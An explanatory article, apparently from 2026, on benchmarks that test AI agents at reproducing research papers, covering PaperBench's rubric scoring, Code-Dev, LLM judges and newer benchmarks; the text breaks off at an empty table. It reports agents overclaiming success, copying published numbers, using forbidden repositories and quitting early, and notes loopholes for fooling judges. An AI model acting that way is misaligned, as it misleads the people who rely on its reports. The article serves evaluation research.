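# Evaluating AI agents that reproduce research papers, and how prompt baselines affect the results

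## What is a paper reproduction benchmark, and where do prompts enter it?

A paper reproduction benchmark tests whether an AI agent can obtain the results reported in a published research paper. It consists of a set of papers, a task based on each paper, and a rule for grading what the agent submits. Most of the papers come from machine learning, where experiments usually run entirely on a computer, but later benchmarks cover other fields. *NatureBench* (2026) lists benchmarks with 111 tasks from astrophysics, 85 from materials science and 10 from physics at the Large Hadron Collider. Its own 90 tasks don't fit this definition, because the agent isn't given the paper's method and tries to beat the published score.

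Scientists want published results checked, but reproducing them is slow and often fails. In one long effort, Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine learning papers without the authors' code and managed 162 (cited in *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026). AI companies also treat reproduction tasks as a sign of how well AI can do AI research. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) proposes its benchmark as a measure for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and OpenAI lists it under "AI Self-Improvement" in its GPT-5.2 safety report.

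### Rerunning, filling in and rebuilding

Suppose researchers train a small program to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. They find that removing the shortest fifth of the training reviews raises test accuracy from 84% to 87%. They publish a paper on this and release the reviews, the filtering function, a training script and a script that measures accuracy. Benchmark designers could turn this paper into three different tasks.

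In a rerunning task, the agent gets everything the authors released. It installs the software the scripts need, works out which script produces which number, runs it and reports the accuracy. CORE-Bench is a well-known example. The agent writes little or no research code, but much can still go wrong. A package may have no version for the machine's processor, or the agent may evaluate the model trained on all the reviews and report its 84% as the new method's result. In the part of RECLAIM that covers papers with released code, data and trained models, Salunkhe and colleagues found that 18 of 136 runs had measured the wrong released item.

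In a filling-in task, the benchmark's makers delete the body of the filtering function and keep the rest of the repository. The agent has to learn from the paper that the authors dropped the shortest fifth from the training set only, write the function, run the experiment and report the result. Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) built the AutoExperiment benchmark this way in *From Reproduction to Replication*. They took four papers, chose 85 functions that the experiments needed, and replaced between one and five at a time with a line that raises an error. An attempt passes if every result is within 5% of what the original code produces. As they remove more functions, the task gets closer to writing all the code.

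Rebuilding means that the agent gets the text but no code, so it has to write the loading, filtering, training and measuring itself. It also has to fill gaps in the paper, such as whether length was counted in words or in characters, and whether the two kinds of review were kept in balance after the cut. The released code would have shown both. Without it, the agent has to guess, or try several readings and see which one gives a result near 87%. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), who train an agent for this work, argue that replication therefore needs the same kind of hypothesis-driven exploration as open-ended research. PaperBench, which sets 20 papers from a 2024 machine learning conference as rebuilding tasks, narrows the gaps a little by giving the agent a page of clarifications from the papers' authors.

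Agents seem to reproduce far fewer papers when the code is missing. Salunkhe and colleagues sorted 100 papers into tiers by what their authors had released. The strongest agent overall, which ran on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and trained models, 27% where it had to train the model itself, and 12% where it had to write the code. Another model, Muse Spark 1.2, did best on the papers without code, at 15%. The team tested only four models, once per paper, and left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost. Each tier also contains different papers, so some of the drop may come from the papers rather than the missing code. AutoExperiment avoids this problem by using the same four papers at every level of difficulty, and its pass rates also fell steeply as difficulty increased.

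Researchers define "reproduction" and "replication" differently. Kim and colleagues use "reproduction" for running existing code and "replication" for writing it from scratch, and Starace and colleagues also call rebuilding "replication" in PaperBench. Social scientists often draw the line elsewhere. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) count anything that uses the original data as reproduction: rerunning the original code, re-implementing the analysis from the paper, or testing whether the result survives other reasonable choices of analysis. For them, replication needs new data. An agent that rebuilds the film review paper using the original reviews has therefore replicated it by PaperBench's definition and reproduced it by Kohler's. "Rerunning" and "rebuilding" are safer words because they refer only to where the code comes from.

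### What an agent consists of

A language model takes in text and produces text. As Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains, it has no memory between calls, and it can request a tool but needs another program to run it. That program is the scaffold. It sends the model the conversation so far, runs the commands the model requests, adds the output to the conversation, trims the conversation when it gets too long, and determines when to stop. The prompts are the texts that people wrote beforehand for the model to read. The model, scaffold and prompts together make up the agent.

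Other sources divide it differently. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, includes the system prompt and tool descriptions in the "scaffolding" and reserves "harness" for the loop that calls the model, though it notes that many products use "harness" for everything except the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "agent harness" and "scaffold" interchangeably, and adds a separate "evaluation harness" that gives out the tasks and grades the results. To find out how much the prompts contribute, it is most useful to treat scaffold and harness as the same thing and count the prompts separately.

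A score reflects the model and the rest of the agent together, a point that Anthropic makes about agent evaluations in general. Kim and colleagues list five components of an agent: the initial prompts, the tool definitions, the way the scaffold prompts the model at each step, the handling of the history, and the model. Two of these are prompts, and the tool definitions are also text that the model reads. Researchers who want to compare models can keep the other components fixed, as Salunkhe and colleagues did by running all four of their models with the same thin scaffold, prompts and budgets. This makes the comparison cleaner, though a particular wording may still suit one model better than another.

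### One task from start to finish

One of the papers in the RECLAIM benchmark presents SharpZO, a method for adapting models that handle both images and text. Before any agent starts, the benchmark's makers choose the result it must reproduce, which is 79.42% accuracy on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images. They also set how close the agent must come and how many hours of graphics processor (GPU) time it may use.

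The agent receives the paper's source text and supplement, links to anything the authors released, and the target number. It has to find the settings behind that number in the paper. The model writes some reasoning and a command, the scaffold runs the command and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. This can repeat for dozens or hundreds of rounds as the agent installs packages, reads error messages, reserves GPU time and watches a training run. At the end, the agent files a report with what it ran, what it measured and its conclusion on whether the result reproduced.

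A second language model, the auditor, then reads the record of the run and the files it left. It traces the reported number back to the computation that produced it and grades the attempt from 0 to 10. A score of 8 or more counts as reproduced, and an attempt that copies the number from the paper scores 0.

The agent's own verdict does not count, and it is often wrong. Across 400 pairs of agent and paper in Salunkhe and colleagues' study, the agents claimed 128 successes and the auditor confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 reproductions and was credited with 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and was credited with 27. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) also treats an agent's final message as insufficient evidence. The finished code is not enough either, because, as the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out, an agent that reproduced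 the number and one that only wrote plausible code can leave identical repositories.

A particular difficulty with these benchmarks is that the paper contains the results the agent is supposed to reproduce. RECLAIM lets the agent see those results and relies on the auditor to catch copying. Starace and colleagues rerun the submitted code on a fresh machine, so that they can distinguish the results of that run from anything the agent typed in. Kim and colleagues delete all numerical results from the paper before the agent reads it. Kohler and colleagues are the strictest. Because agents in early trials often copied the results they could see, their agent gets only a description of the methods and tables with the cells emptied, never the paper itself. Agents therefore work from different material even among rebuilding benchmarks.

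The published number is not always right, either. In RECLAIM, 76 runs followed the method faithfully but missed the target, and without a human reproduction for comparison, nobody can tell how many of those misses were the agent's fault. Hugging Face and the website AlphaXiv used a different scoring rule in a 2026 public challenge to reproduce claims from that year's ICML conference. Fully reproducing or fully falsifying a claim earns two points, and a toy-scale reproduction earns one (Hugging Face, 2026).

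### Which prompts are involved

The system prompt contains standing instructions for how the agent should work. In BasicAgent, the simplest PaperBench agent, these instructions are to build the solution step by step, use the tools rather than only give advice, and keep working until time runs out.

The task instructions specify what the agent must produce. PaperBench's instructions tell the agent where the paper is stored, what the submission must contain, which websites it would be cheating to use and how partial credit works. They also include a worked example based on a toy "paper" whose only finding is that "strawberry" contains three r's. Some task instructions are written for any agent that takes part. For example, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the guide to the challenge, addresses its reader as a coding agent and prescribes a template for the logbook.

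The system prompt and the task instructions nominally have separate jobs, but in PaperBench they overlap. The task instructions also urge the agent to use all its time, and the system prompt also names the script that the submission must contain, so rewriting only one of them leaves part of the old advice in force. Scaffolds can add more text during the run. For example, if the model in PaperBench's IterativeAgent replies without a tool call, the scaffold sends a message telling it to take the next step.

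Prompts are also part of the methods being compared. Researchers who propose a new reproduction method often split the work into steps and write a prompt for each. Kohler and colleagues, for example, use one prompt to extract the methods from the paper and another for the agent that writes the code. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) compares a new method with two general coding agents, ReAct and OpenHands, and three systems made for reproduction, Paper2Code, DeepCode and AutoReproduce. Such systems differ in their prompts as well as their design, so a comparison of their results partly reflects their prompts.

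The judge's prompt is the one the agent never reads. PaperBench's judge is a language model that looks at one requirement at a time. It is prompted to describe what a correct solution would look like, compare that with the submitted files, be strict, and give a 0 or a 1. For Code-Dev, the cheaper variant that grades the code without running it, the judge's prompt omits the passages about running the code. Rewording the judge's prompt could change a score even if the agent's work stayed the same.

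### Static prompts, adaptations and baselines

A static prompt is one that researchers finalize before the evaluation and do not revise in response to results while the evaluation runs. An author-provided prompt is one that researchers released with a benchmark or an earlier method for others to reuse. Adaptation is any change to an author-provided prompt before using it in a new experiment, from a corrected file path to a new paragraph of advice. The baseline is the simpler or earlier system that researchers compare with their new one.

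Starace and colleagues adapted BasicAgent's system prompt from that of a basic agent in Inspect, evaluation software from the UK AI Safety Institute. They changed it after preliminary experiments in which some models described a plan but never called a tool. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 tried to deliver the entire replication in a single message, and others skipped much of the paper or declared themselves finished almost at once. The revised prompt uses capital letters to stress that the model must do the work itself. The team kept the wording fixed for the main experiment and offered the resulting scores as an initial baseline. Because the prompt is published, anyone can now reuse it as an author-provided prompt.

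The "static" prompt was still tuned in preliminary experiments. Those experiments used a few papers that later appeared in the test, and the edits addressed behaviors of particular models, which a newer model may not share.

Researchers also adapt whole methods as baselines. Kim and colleagues tested whether a fixed sequence of steps could match an agent that chooses its own next action. They took a pipeline designed for repairing software and replaced its steps with retrieving the relevant text and code, writing the missing function, and running the experiment. The fixed pipeline performed worse than the agent. They acknowledge that a pipeline crafted by hand for their benchmark might have done better, and the same caveat applies to any baseline adapted by the researchers whose method beat it.

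PaperBench (Starace et al.) supplies task instructions but sets no rule for how a scaffold must use them, and it expressly allows scaffolds to prompt the model with different wording. Two agents can therefore receive different instructions and both produce valid PaperBench scores.

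## How does PaperBench grade an attempt to rebuild a paper, and can the grade be trusted?

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, uses the same papers, rules and grading method whatever scaffold and prompts researchers choose. The makers of several later benchmarks compare their own with it. To score an agent's work as a percentage, PaperBench runs the submitted code on a new machine, then uses a language model to check the outcome against a long list of requirements. Most of the doubt about the score comes from the language model's check.

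### Papers, rules and a script

Starace and colleagues chose their 20 papers from the Spotlight and Oral papers at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They first used GPT-4o to discard papers that were impractical to rebuild, such as pure theory, work that needed several machines, and experiments that relied on closed models or new data from human participants. They then wrote to 42 authors, and 20 agreed to help. The set is probably easier to rebuild than a random sample from the conference, since every paper's experiments run on one machine and every paper has an author willing to answer questions.

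Each author checked the rubric for their paper and supplied clarifications. The agent receives these in an addendum, which also lists parts it can skip. Some papers have a second addendum with reference information that only the judge sees. The agent never sees the rubric, so it has to work out from the paper which results matter most.

The agent can search the web, but it may not use the authors' repository or any replication posted by others. Starace and colleagues searched the agents' logs for the forbidden addresses, read the matches by hand, and gave a zero to the 10 of 646 runs that had used one. This check can't detect whether the authors' code was in a model's training data. The team thought this was unlikely for the models of early 2025, because the papers were new, but warned that it could inflate the scores of later models.

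Every submission needs a script named reproduce.sh that installs the code's dependencies, runs the experiments and writes out the results. When the agent's time is up, the benchmark's software copies the repository to a fresh virtual machine with one A10 GPU and runs the script there. A submission without the script can still earn credit for its code, but not for requirements that depend on running the code. In the first experiments, the scripts could run for up to 12 hours but finished in five and a half minutes on average, which suggests that few agents had set up anything close to the papers' full experiments.

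### The 8,316 requirements

Each rubric starts with a single statement, that the submission reproduces the paper's core contributions. Starace and colleagues split this statement into smaller and smaller parts until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. The judge grades only the items that are not split further, called leaves, and gives each a 0 or 1. The rubrics for the 20 papers have 8,316 leaves in total.

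A Code Development leaf passes if the source code appears to implement what the leaf describes correctly, an Execution leaf passes if running reproduce.sh carried out the step it describes, and a Result Match leaf passes if the output agrees with a finding in the paper. For example, one of the 20 papers is about forecasting which examples a language model will forget when engineers update it. Its rubric includes a Code Development leaf for generating a model's predictions on a certain dataset, an Execution leaf for evaluating a stripped-down version of the forecasting method in every set-up and recording the scores, and a Result Match leaf for the finding that the stripped-down version scores worse on average.

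Of the 8,316 leaves, 3,674 are about code, 4,076 about execution and only 566 about results. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that results alone would settle whether an agent had replicated a paper, but results are so hard to match that every early agent would have scored close to zero. Grading only the code wouldn't be enough, because in practice nobody can fully verify code without running it.

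The judge sees different files for each type of leaf. For a Result Match leaf, it sees the documentation, the script, the log and any output files the run created or changed, but not the source code. The rerun and the check on file dates guard against results typed in beforehand, but they might not stop a program that writes the paper's numbers into a new table when it runs. Such a program should fail the Code Development leaves, where the judge reads the source code, but it might still get credit for results. Starace and colleagues say they can't rule out loopholes, and they leave tests with deliberately deceptive submissions to later work.

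### From leaves to a percentage

Each item in the tree has a weight, which reflects its importance relative to the other items under the same heading. The score of a heading is the weighted average of the scores below it:

score of a heading = sum of (weight × score) for the items under it ÷ sum of their weights

The calculation starts at the leaves and ends at the top of the tree with the replication score. A small rubric for the film review paper described earlier could look like this, with the grades for one imaginary attempt in the last column:

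| Heading (weight) | Leaf | Type | Weight under heading | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method (2) | The code drops the shortest fifth of reviews from the training set only | Code Development | 3 | 1 |
| Method (2) | The code trains the classifier with the paper's settings | Code Development | 1 | 0 |
| Experiment (1) | The script trains and tests a model on all the reviews | Execution | 1 | 1 |
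| Experiment (1) | The script trains and tests a model on the filtered reviews | Execution | 1 | 0 |
| Result (1) | Filtering raises accuracy by about three points | Result Match | 1 | 0 |

Method scores (3 × 1 + 1 × 0) ÷ 4 = 0.75, Experiment scores 0.5 and Result scores 0. The replication score is (2 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) ÷ 4 = 0.5, or 50%.

The attempt earns 50% even though its run on the filtered reviews failed and it didn't reproduce the paper's one finding. So a replication score of 50% doesn't mean that the agent reproduced half of a paper's results or has an even chance of reproducing the next paper.

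The weights also determine how much a grading mistake changes the score. The leaf about the filter carries three quarters of the weight of a heading that carries half of the total, so it is worth 37.5% of the score. If the judge wrongly failed it, the attempt's score would drop from 50% to 12.5%. Real rubrics spread the weight over more leaves, from 69 for one paper to 1,963 for another. Since every paper counts equally in the final average, a mistake on a short rubric will usually affect that average more than a mistake on a long one.

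Starace and colleagues defend the small number of papers by pointing to the thousands of separate requirements, but this defense is weakened because requirements within a paper often pass or fail together. If a script crashes early, most of the Execution and Result Match leaves fail. The leaves are also concentrated in a few papers. One paper, on training neural networks to solve physics equations, has 1,815 of the 4,076 Execution leaves.

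A perfect score may also be unattainable. The team found that the original authors' repositories were often incomplete or contained bugs, so it did not expect them to score 100%. The team accepts that someone else could write a different, equally valid rubric for the same paper.

### The first scores, in 2025

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the main experiment, averaging 21.0% over the 20 papers, with three runs each. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models scored 6% or less. These models are long out of date, but the breakdown by type of requirement still helps in interpreting later scores. Claude earned 35.4% of the available credit for code, 1.8% for execution and 0.7% for results, so its 21.0% came almost entirely from code that looked right to the judge.

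Starace and colleagues measured human performance by recruiting eight people who held or were working toward doctorates in machine learning. They collected three independent attempts at each of four papers, and after a week they extended only the best attempt at each. One of those attempts stopped at 24 hours. On the other three papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. o1 scored higher at first, but it hardly improved after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day.

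The comparison is small and somewhat favors the humans, because it takes the best of three people on each paper while o1's curve averages three runs. Participants could also use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so 41.4% is a score for experts working with the AI assistants of the time. These experts earned only 8.9% of the credit for results, compared with 72.4% for code. A low score on results therefore doesn't prove that an agent is worse than an expert who has a few days to work.

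### The cheaper variant, Code-Dev

Starace and colleagues estimated that one 12-hour attempt by o1 cost about $400 in model use, or $8,000 for all 20 papers, plus $66 per paper for grading. To lower the cost, they released Code-Dev, which skips the run on the fresh machine and counts only the Code Development leaves. It doesn't need a graphics processor, and it cuts grading costs to about $10 per paper.

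Under Code-Dev, only the two leaves under Method would remain in the film review rubric, and the same attempt would score 75% instead of 50%. Real scores also rise because Code-Dev leaves out the requirements that agents find hardest. With the IterativeAgent scaffold, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full benchmark.

The cheap score is a poor guide to the full one, at least for o1. The correlation between the two was 0.48, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives 0.23, so differences in Code-Dev scores accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in full scores. The best-fitting line was:

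full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 0.05

An attempt that scores 60% on Code-Dev would have an expected score of 32% on the full benchmark, but its actual score could be far from that. Starace and colleagues recommend Code-Dev only as a noisy first indication.

A test can predict single attempts badly and still rank models well, so a correlation for one model doesn't show whether this test ranks models well. The first experiments give only weak evidence that it does. Across nine combinations of model and scaffold, excluding one extended run, ranking by credit for code gives the same order as ranking by full score, except that the last two swap places. But the full scores consisted almost entirely of credit for code, so the two rankings could hardly have differed. They could diverge more as agents get better at running their experiments.

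### How often the judge is wrong

Grading one attempt by hand can take an expert tens of hours, so PaperBench uses a program called SimpleJudge, which grades with a language model. For each leaf, the model reads the paper, the addenda, some neighboring requirements and the relevant files from the submission. If the files are too long to fit in its context, it ranks them by relevance and reads at most the top ten. In a large repository, it could miss correct code in a file it ranked too low.

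Starace and colleagues built a second benchmark, JudgeEval, to measure the judge's mistakes. They took partial replications of five papers, some written from scratch and some adapted from the authors' code, and graded every leaf by hand. They then compared the grades of several judge models with their own, using a measure called F1. It combines precision, the share of the judge's passes that the humans confirmed, with recall, the share of the humans' passes that the judge also gave:

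F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Perfect agreement gives an F1 of 1. Random guessing scored 0.49 on JudgeEval, so we should measure a judge by how far it scores above 0.49.

| Judge model | F1 | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

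The team chose o3-mini as the grader, which was nearly as good as o1 at less than a tenth of the price. They estimated that a human expert would cost about $1,200 per paper. o3-mini's accuracy was 0.83, so it graded roughly one leaf in six incorrectly.

The judge did best on results, with an F1 of 0.94, followed by 0.82 on execution and 0.72 on code. Code is probably harder to grade because the judge has to decide whether a program would do what the paper describes without seeing it run, whereas it can check a result by comparing a number in an output file with the paper. Code-Dev contains only code leaves, the type the judge grades worst.

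The judge's mistakes wouldn't cancel out over hundreds of leaves, even if they were purely random. Suppose the judge failed 17% of the leaves that deserved to pass and passed 17% of the rest. An agent that deserved 20% would receive 0.83 × 20% + 0.17 × 80%, or about 30%. An agent that deserved 60% would receive about 57%, so the gap between them would shrink from 40 points to 26.

But the real mistakes can't be spread that evenly. As an agent, o3-mini scored 2.6% on the full benchmark, so the judge can't have wrongly passed more than 2.6% of the weight in those attempts. A nearly empty repository is easy to grade, so the judge probably makes most of its mistakes on the long, plausible code that stronger agents submit.

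JudgeEval is limited because it covers only five papers and treats the human grades as correct, even though people who grade replication work don't always agree. In *ReplicatorBench* (2026), a benchmark for replications in the social and behavioral sciences, three people with research experience graded each of 128 steps in agents' work. Their agreement was only moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.591 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). If PaperBench's graders differed as much, some of the judge's apparent mistakes would really be disagreements among humans. Such disagreement is probably less common in PaperBench because its leaves are narrow and graded pass or fail.

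### Judging code that nobody runs

The weak result on code fits with what Zhao, Sang and colleagues (2025) found in *AUTOREPRODUCE*, on a benchmark of 13 papers. They had o1 grade the same generated code against five key points it had extracted from the paper, against a cleaned-up version of the paper's original implementation, and against both together. Five students also graded code by hand. When o1 had only the key points, its grades correlated with the students' at between 0.37 and 0.52, depending on which system had written the code. When it had both, they correlated at between 0.78 and 0.83.

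The grades based on the paper alone were also too generous. PaperCoder, the system from the Paper2Code project, received 90 out of 100 for agreement with the papers, although only 18% of its programs ran. AutoReproduce received 91 with the same underlying model, and 92% of its programs ran. When o1 was also given the authors' code, the grades fell to 60 for PaperCoder and 75 for AutoReproduce. Zhao and colleagues attribute the inflated grades to how general written descriptions are, since code can broadly match a description and still get the details wrong.

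PaperBench's judge normally works without the authors' code too, so it may overrate submissions in the same way. The effect may be smaller for two reasons. PaperBench's rubrics are much more detailed than five key points written by a model, and the papers' authors checked them. The students in the AutoReproduce study also had the authors' code, so it isn't surprising that a judge with the same code agreed with them more.

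Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, tested whether a judge that doesn't run code detects when the code gets much worse, using programming questions rather than papers. After further training, two versions of a model wrote invalid Python in 63% to 67% of their attempts. Yet for the version trained on rewards from a language-model judge, the judge accepted at least one of 32 attempts on 93.95% of the questions, down from 96.67% before that training. With 128 attempts per question, the judge accepted at least one answer on 96.44% of the questions, while at least one passed execution tests on only 28.27%.

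Accepting a question if any of 128 attempts passes gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. Code-Dev doesn't score agents that way, so the effect there should be smaller. But Fetanat recommends reporting the share of answers that pass Python's syntax check next to every score from a judge, and this would take almost no extra work for Code-Dev.

There is also a case for grading code without running it. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *SA-Bench*, point out that a program's final numbers depend on random seeds, software versions and computing budgets as well as on whether the code follows the paper. Code with a misread formula can also run without any error. They therefore had GPT-5.5 grade how well generated code matched 1,491 specific claims from 30 papers, on a five-step scale from absent to faithful. When they checked 200 of its grades by hand, they agreed with about 87%. Most disagreements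 were about whether the core of a method was incomplete or missing.

This agreement rate looks better than PaperBench's F1 score of 0.72 on code, and a newer judge model may well be part of the reason. But the two measures aren't directly comparable. The checkers also appear to have seen the judge's grades and evidence, and it is easier to agree with a grade than to arrive at it independently.

### Judging whole runs

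Salunkhe and colleagues used a stricter check for RECLAIM's auditor, which was based on Claude Sonnet 5. Three people graded 396 runs, one person per run, without seeing the auditor's scores. The auditor reached an F1 of 0.82 on whether a run had reproduced its target. The team compares this with PaperBench's 0.83, but their figure is for single verdicts on whole runs, while PaperBench's is for individual leaves, hundreds of which may go into one score.

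The RECLAIM auditor can also write and run scripts to recompute a metric from the saved outputs, whereas PaperBench's judge can only read. The auditor is told to treat the agent's report as unverified claims. PaperBench's judge is given the agent's README for every type of leaf, but its prompt doesn't warn it to distrust what the agent wrote there.

An auditor can agree with human reviewers on nearly every outcome and still miss many of the invalid ones. In *ReproBridge* (2026), two people reviewed 818 outcomes from attempts to reproduce machine learning results and found 39 invalid. An auditor based on OpenAI's Codex caught 31 of the 39, and one based on Claude caught 24. Each wrongly flagged four valid outcomes. Both auditors agreed with the humans on more than 97% of the 818 outcomes, but an auditor that never flagged anything would have agreed on 95%. Recall on the invalid outcomes, 79.5%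 for Codex and 61.5% for Claude, shows much better how many false successes get through.

### Changing the judge model

JudgeEval measures how accurate different judges are, but not how much an agent's replication score would change if another model graded it. Evidence on that comes from other benchmarks, and the results vary with how much guidance the judge gets. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an extreme case from AI-Researcher, a system that writes whole papers. In direct comparisons with human originals, one language model rated 13.64% of the system's papers as comparable, while another rated 81.82% as comparable.

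With a good rubric, the choice of judge can matter very little. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), a study of exam answers, the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores, and small models gave the same grades as the most expensive ones. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges agreed less. Nearly all of the rubric's benefit came from the official answer it contained. PaperBench's leaves describe what the code should do but don't usually include a correct implementation, so the choice of judge probably matters more there than it did for the exams. The improvement Zhao and colleagues got from showing o1 the authors' code also suggests that a reference answer helps.

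Judges can differ in strictness even when they answer yes-or-no questions like PaperBench's. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of how well models follow instructions over several turns, three judges graded identical responses from 14 models. The average pass rate was 61.2% with GPT-5.5 as the judge and 68.1% with Claude Opus 4.6. That 6.9-point gap is several times larger than the 1.8 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. If different judges score two models, one model could easily look better only because its judge was more lenient.

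A judge's strictness matters less when the same judge grades every agent, because a stricter or more lenient judge may still rank the agents in the same order. In *OmniaBench* (2026), which tests general-purpose agents, five judges agreed only moderately on individual items but ranked the runs in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.82. The main comparison in *ReproBridge*, between original and cleaned-up research materials, also came out the same way under both auditors.

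However, changing the judge can change the rankings. In *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark built on dialogues, GPT-5.5 came first when GPT-5.4 was the judge, but Qwen3.5-397B came first when either Claude Opus 4.7 or Kimi K2.6 was. This could be because GPT-5.4 favored a model from its own company, but 50 dialogues and three judges are too few to establish this. PaperBench's first results show no obvious favoritism, since an OpenAI judge gave an Anthropic model the highest score.

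The judge's reliability also depends on its prompt and on how many rubric items it grades at once. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), which covers coding and research tasks, found that weaker judge models were very sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and that grading several items in one call involved a trade-off between cost and accuracy. PaperBench grades each item in a separate call, which is why grading one paper takes about 50 million input tokens. Starace and colleagues tried having the judge grade whole branches of the rubric at once. On one submission this cut the cost tenfold and made the grading only slightly worse, but they also saw cases where it worked badly.

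The developers who ported PaperBench to the Inspect evaluation software tell users to keep the same judge model whenever they compare agents. Their version of SimpleJudge accepts only OpenAI models because of how it counts tokens. Using o3-mini keeps new scores comparable with those from 2025, but it has a known weakness in judging code. Researchers who have the old submissions can switch to a better judge and still compare scores by grading old and new work with the same model, paying only for the grading.

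## How well do agents rebuild published work from the paper alone?

As of late 2026, agents can write plausible code for most of what a machine learning paper describes, but they seldom reproduce all of a paper's main results. Developers report PaperBench scores as high as 93.0%. On PaperBenchX, a newer benchmark that covers other sciences, the best agent fully reproduced 13 of 93 papers. These figures do not contradict each other, because the first is a benchmark score and the second counts only full reproductions.

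### The developers' PaperBench scores

In its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI says its Kimi K2.5 model averaged 63.5% over five runs on PaperBench Code-Dev, in which a judge reads the code but nobody runs it. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists the score under PaperBench, which it describes as a test that includes running experiments and reproducing results, so a reader could easily mistake 63.5% for a score on the full benchmark. Moonshot names the scaffold it used for some other benchmarks, but for PaperBench it names neither the scaffold nor the judge model. Claude Opus 4.5 (72.9%) and GPT-5.2 (63.7%) scored higher in Moonshot's own tests.

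Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reports in its 2026 model card that Qwen3.8-Max scored 93.0% on PaperBench Code-Dev. The results table labels the benchmark only "PaperBench", but a note below it specifies Code-Dev with the BasicAgent scaffold and a limit of 12 hours per run. Qwen averaged three runs and used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge the code. The same row lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 90.5%, Claude Fable 5 at 88.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 80.3% and the previous Qwen model, Qwen3.7-Max, at 64.8%.

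OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev in early 2025. Scores have since risen by 50 points, and changes in judges and scaffolds probably can't account for that. The gaps between the top models are harder to interpret. Qwen3.8-Max scored 28 points higher than its predecessor and overtook Fable 5, yet the same model card shows Fable 5 well ahead on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, by 80.0 to 67.7. The card doesn't explain why Qwen3.8-Max is relatively so strong on PaperBench. It may have seen the papers' code in training, a risk with later models that Starace and colleagues warned about, though this could have helped every model in the row. The card also gives no accuracy figure for Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge, so a lead of two or three points is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

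Neither developer published a score for the full benchmark alongside these, so we can't tell from their figures whether the code ran or produced the papers' results.

### PaperBenchX

*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from UniPat AI, extends rebuilding to papers in antennas, optics, chemistry, materials science, biology and robotics. For each of 93 papers, an expert chose one important claim and wrote a task around it. Unlike PaperBench's tasks, most of these require specialized simulation software. A program can run without errors and print believable numbers but still simulate the wrong physical object.

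One public task involves a grating, a stack of thin layers with slots cut through it, that responds sharply to light at certain wavelengths (its resonances). The agent gets the paper, including its published numbers, along with a specification of what to simulate, a working installation of the simulator and a skeleton submission to fill in. It has seven hours to simulate the grating without slots and then at four slot widths. It must hand in the raw spectra, the simulator's logs and evidence that a finer simulation gives the same answer. If it can't identify one of the resonances, it must report that instead of using the paper's value.

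As in PaperBench, the agent never sees the rubric, and the evaluators delete its output files and rerun its reproduce.sh script in a fresh environment. They also switch off the network. Only files from this rerun count as evidence. Automatic checks handle units, file formats and numerical tolerances, and GPT-5.6 Sol judges whatever needs scientific interpretation. The judge has reference results from the experts' own working solution, whereas PaperBench's judge usually has no correct implementation to compare with.

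The rubrics contain 3,168 requirements, each scored from 0 to 1. As in PaperBench, a task's score is the weighted average of its requirement scores. Wu and colleagues report a partial score, which is the average task score, and a full rate, which is the share of tasks that score above 90%.

GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, had the highest partial score (59.08%) and the highest full rate (13.98%). Across the ten agents, 80 of 930 attempts passed the 90% mark. All 80 were on the same 22 tasks, and no agent fully reproduced any of the other 71. Average scores by field ranged from 34% for radio-frequency filters to 84% for materials science, but these fields have only five and four tasks, respectively.

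The threshold is reachable in principle. Before admitting a task, the experts had to get their own solution through the same clean run within the final computing limits. They also scored successful, partial and invalid solutions to check that the rubric could tell them apart. PaperBench offers less assurance that full marks are attainable, since its designers didn't expect even the original authors' code to earn them.

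Results from physics support the same conclusion. *PRBench* gives an agent only a physics paper and instructions, and the agent has to write the algorithms from scratch and match the published numbers. Research groups at Peking University contributed the tasks. The best agent, Codex with the older GPT-5.3-Codex model, had a mean score of 34%, which should be compared with PaperBenchX's partial scores rather than its full rates.

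### How a model can score 93% and 5%

Wu and colleagues tested ten models, three of which are also in Qwen's table. The table below compares the results for those three, with GPT-6 Astra added for reference. In the PaperBenchX rubric, modeling covers the scientific set-up and its parameters, and validation covers the analysis and whether the numbers support the paper's claim.

| Model | PaperBench Code-Dev | PaperBenchX modeling | PaperBenchX validation | PaperBenchX partial score | PaperBenchX full rate |
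|---|---|---|---|---|---|
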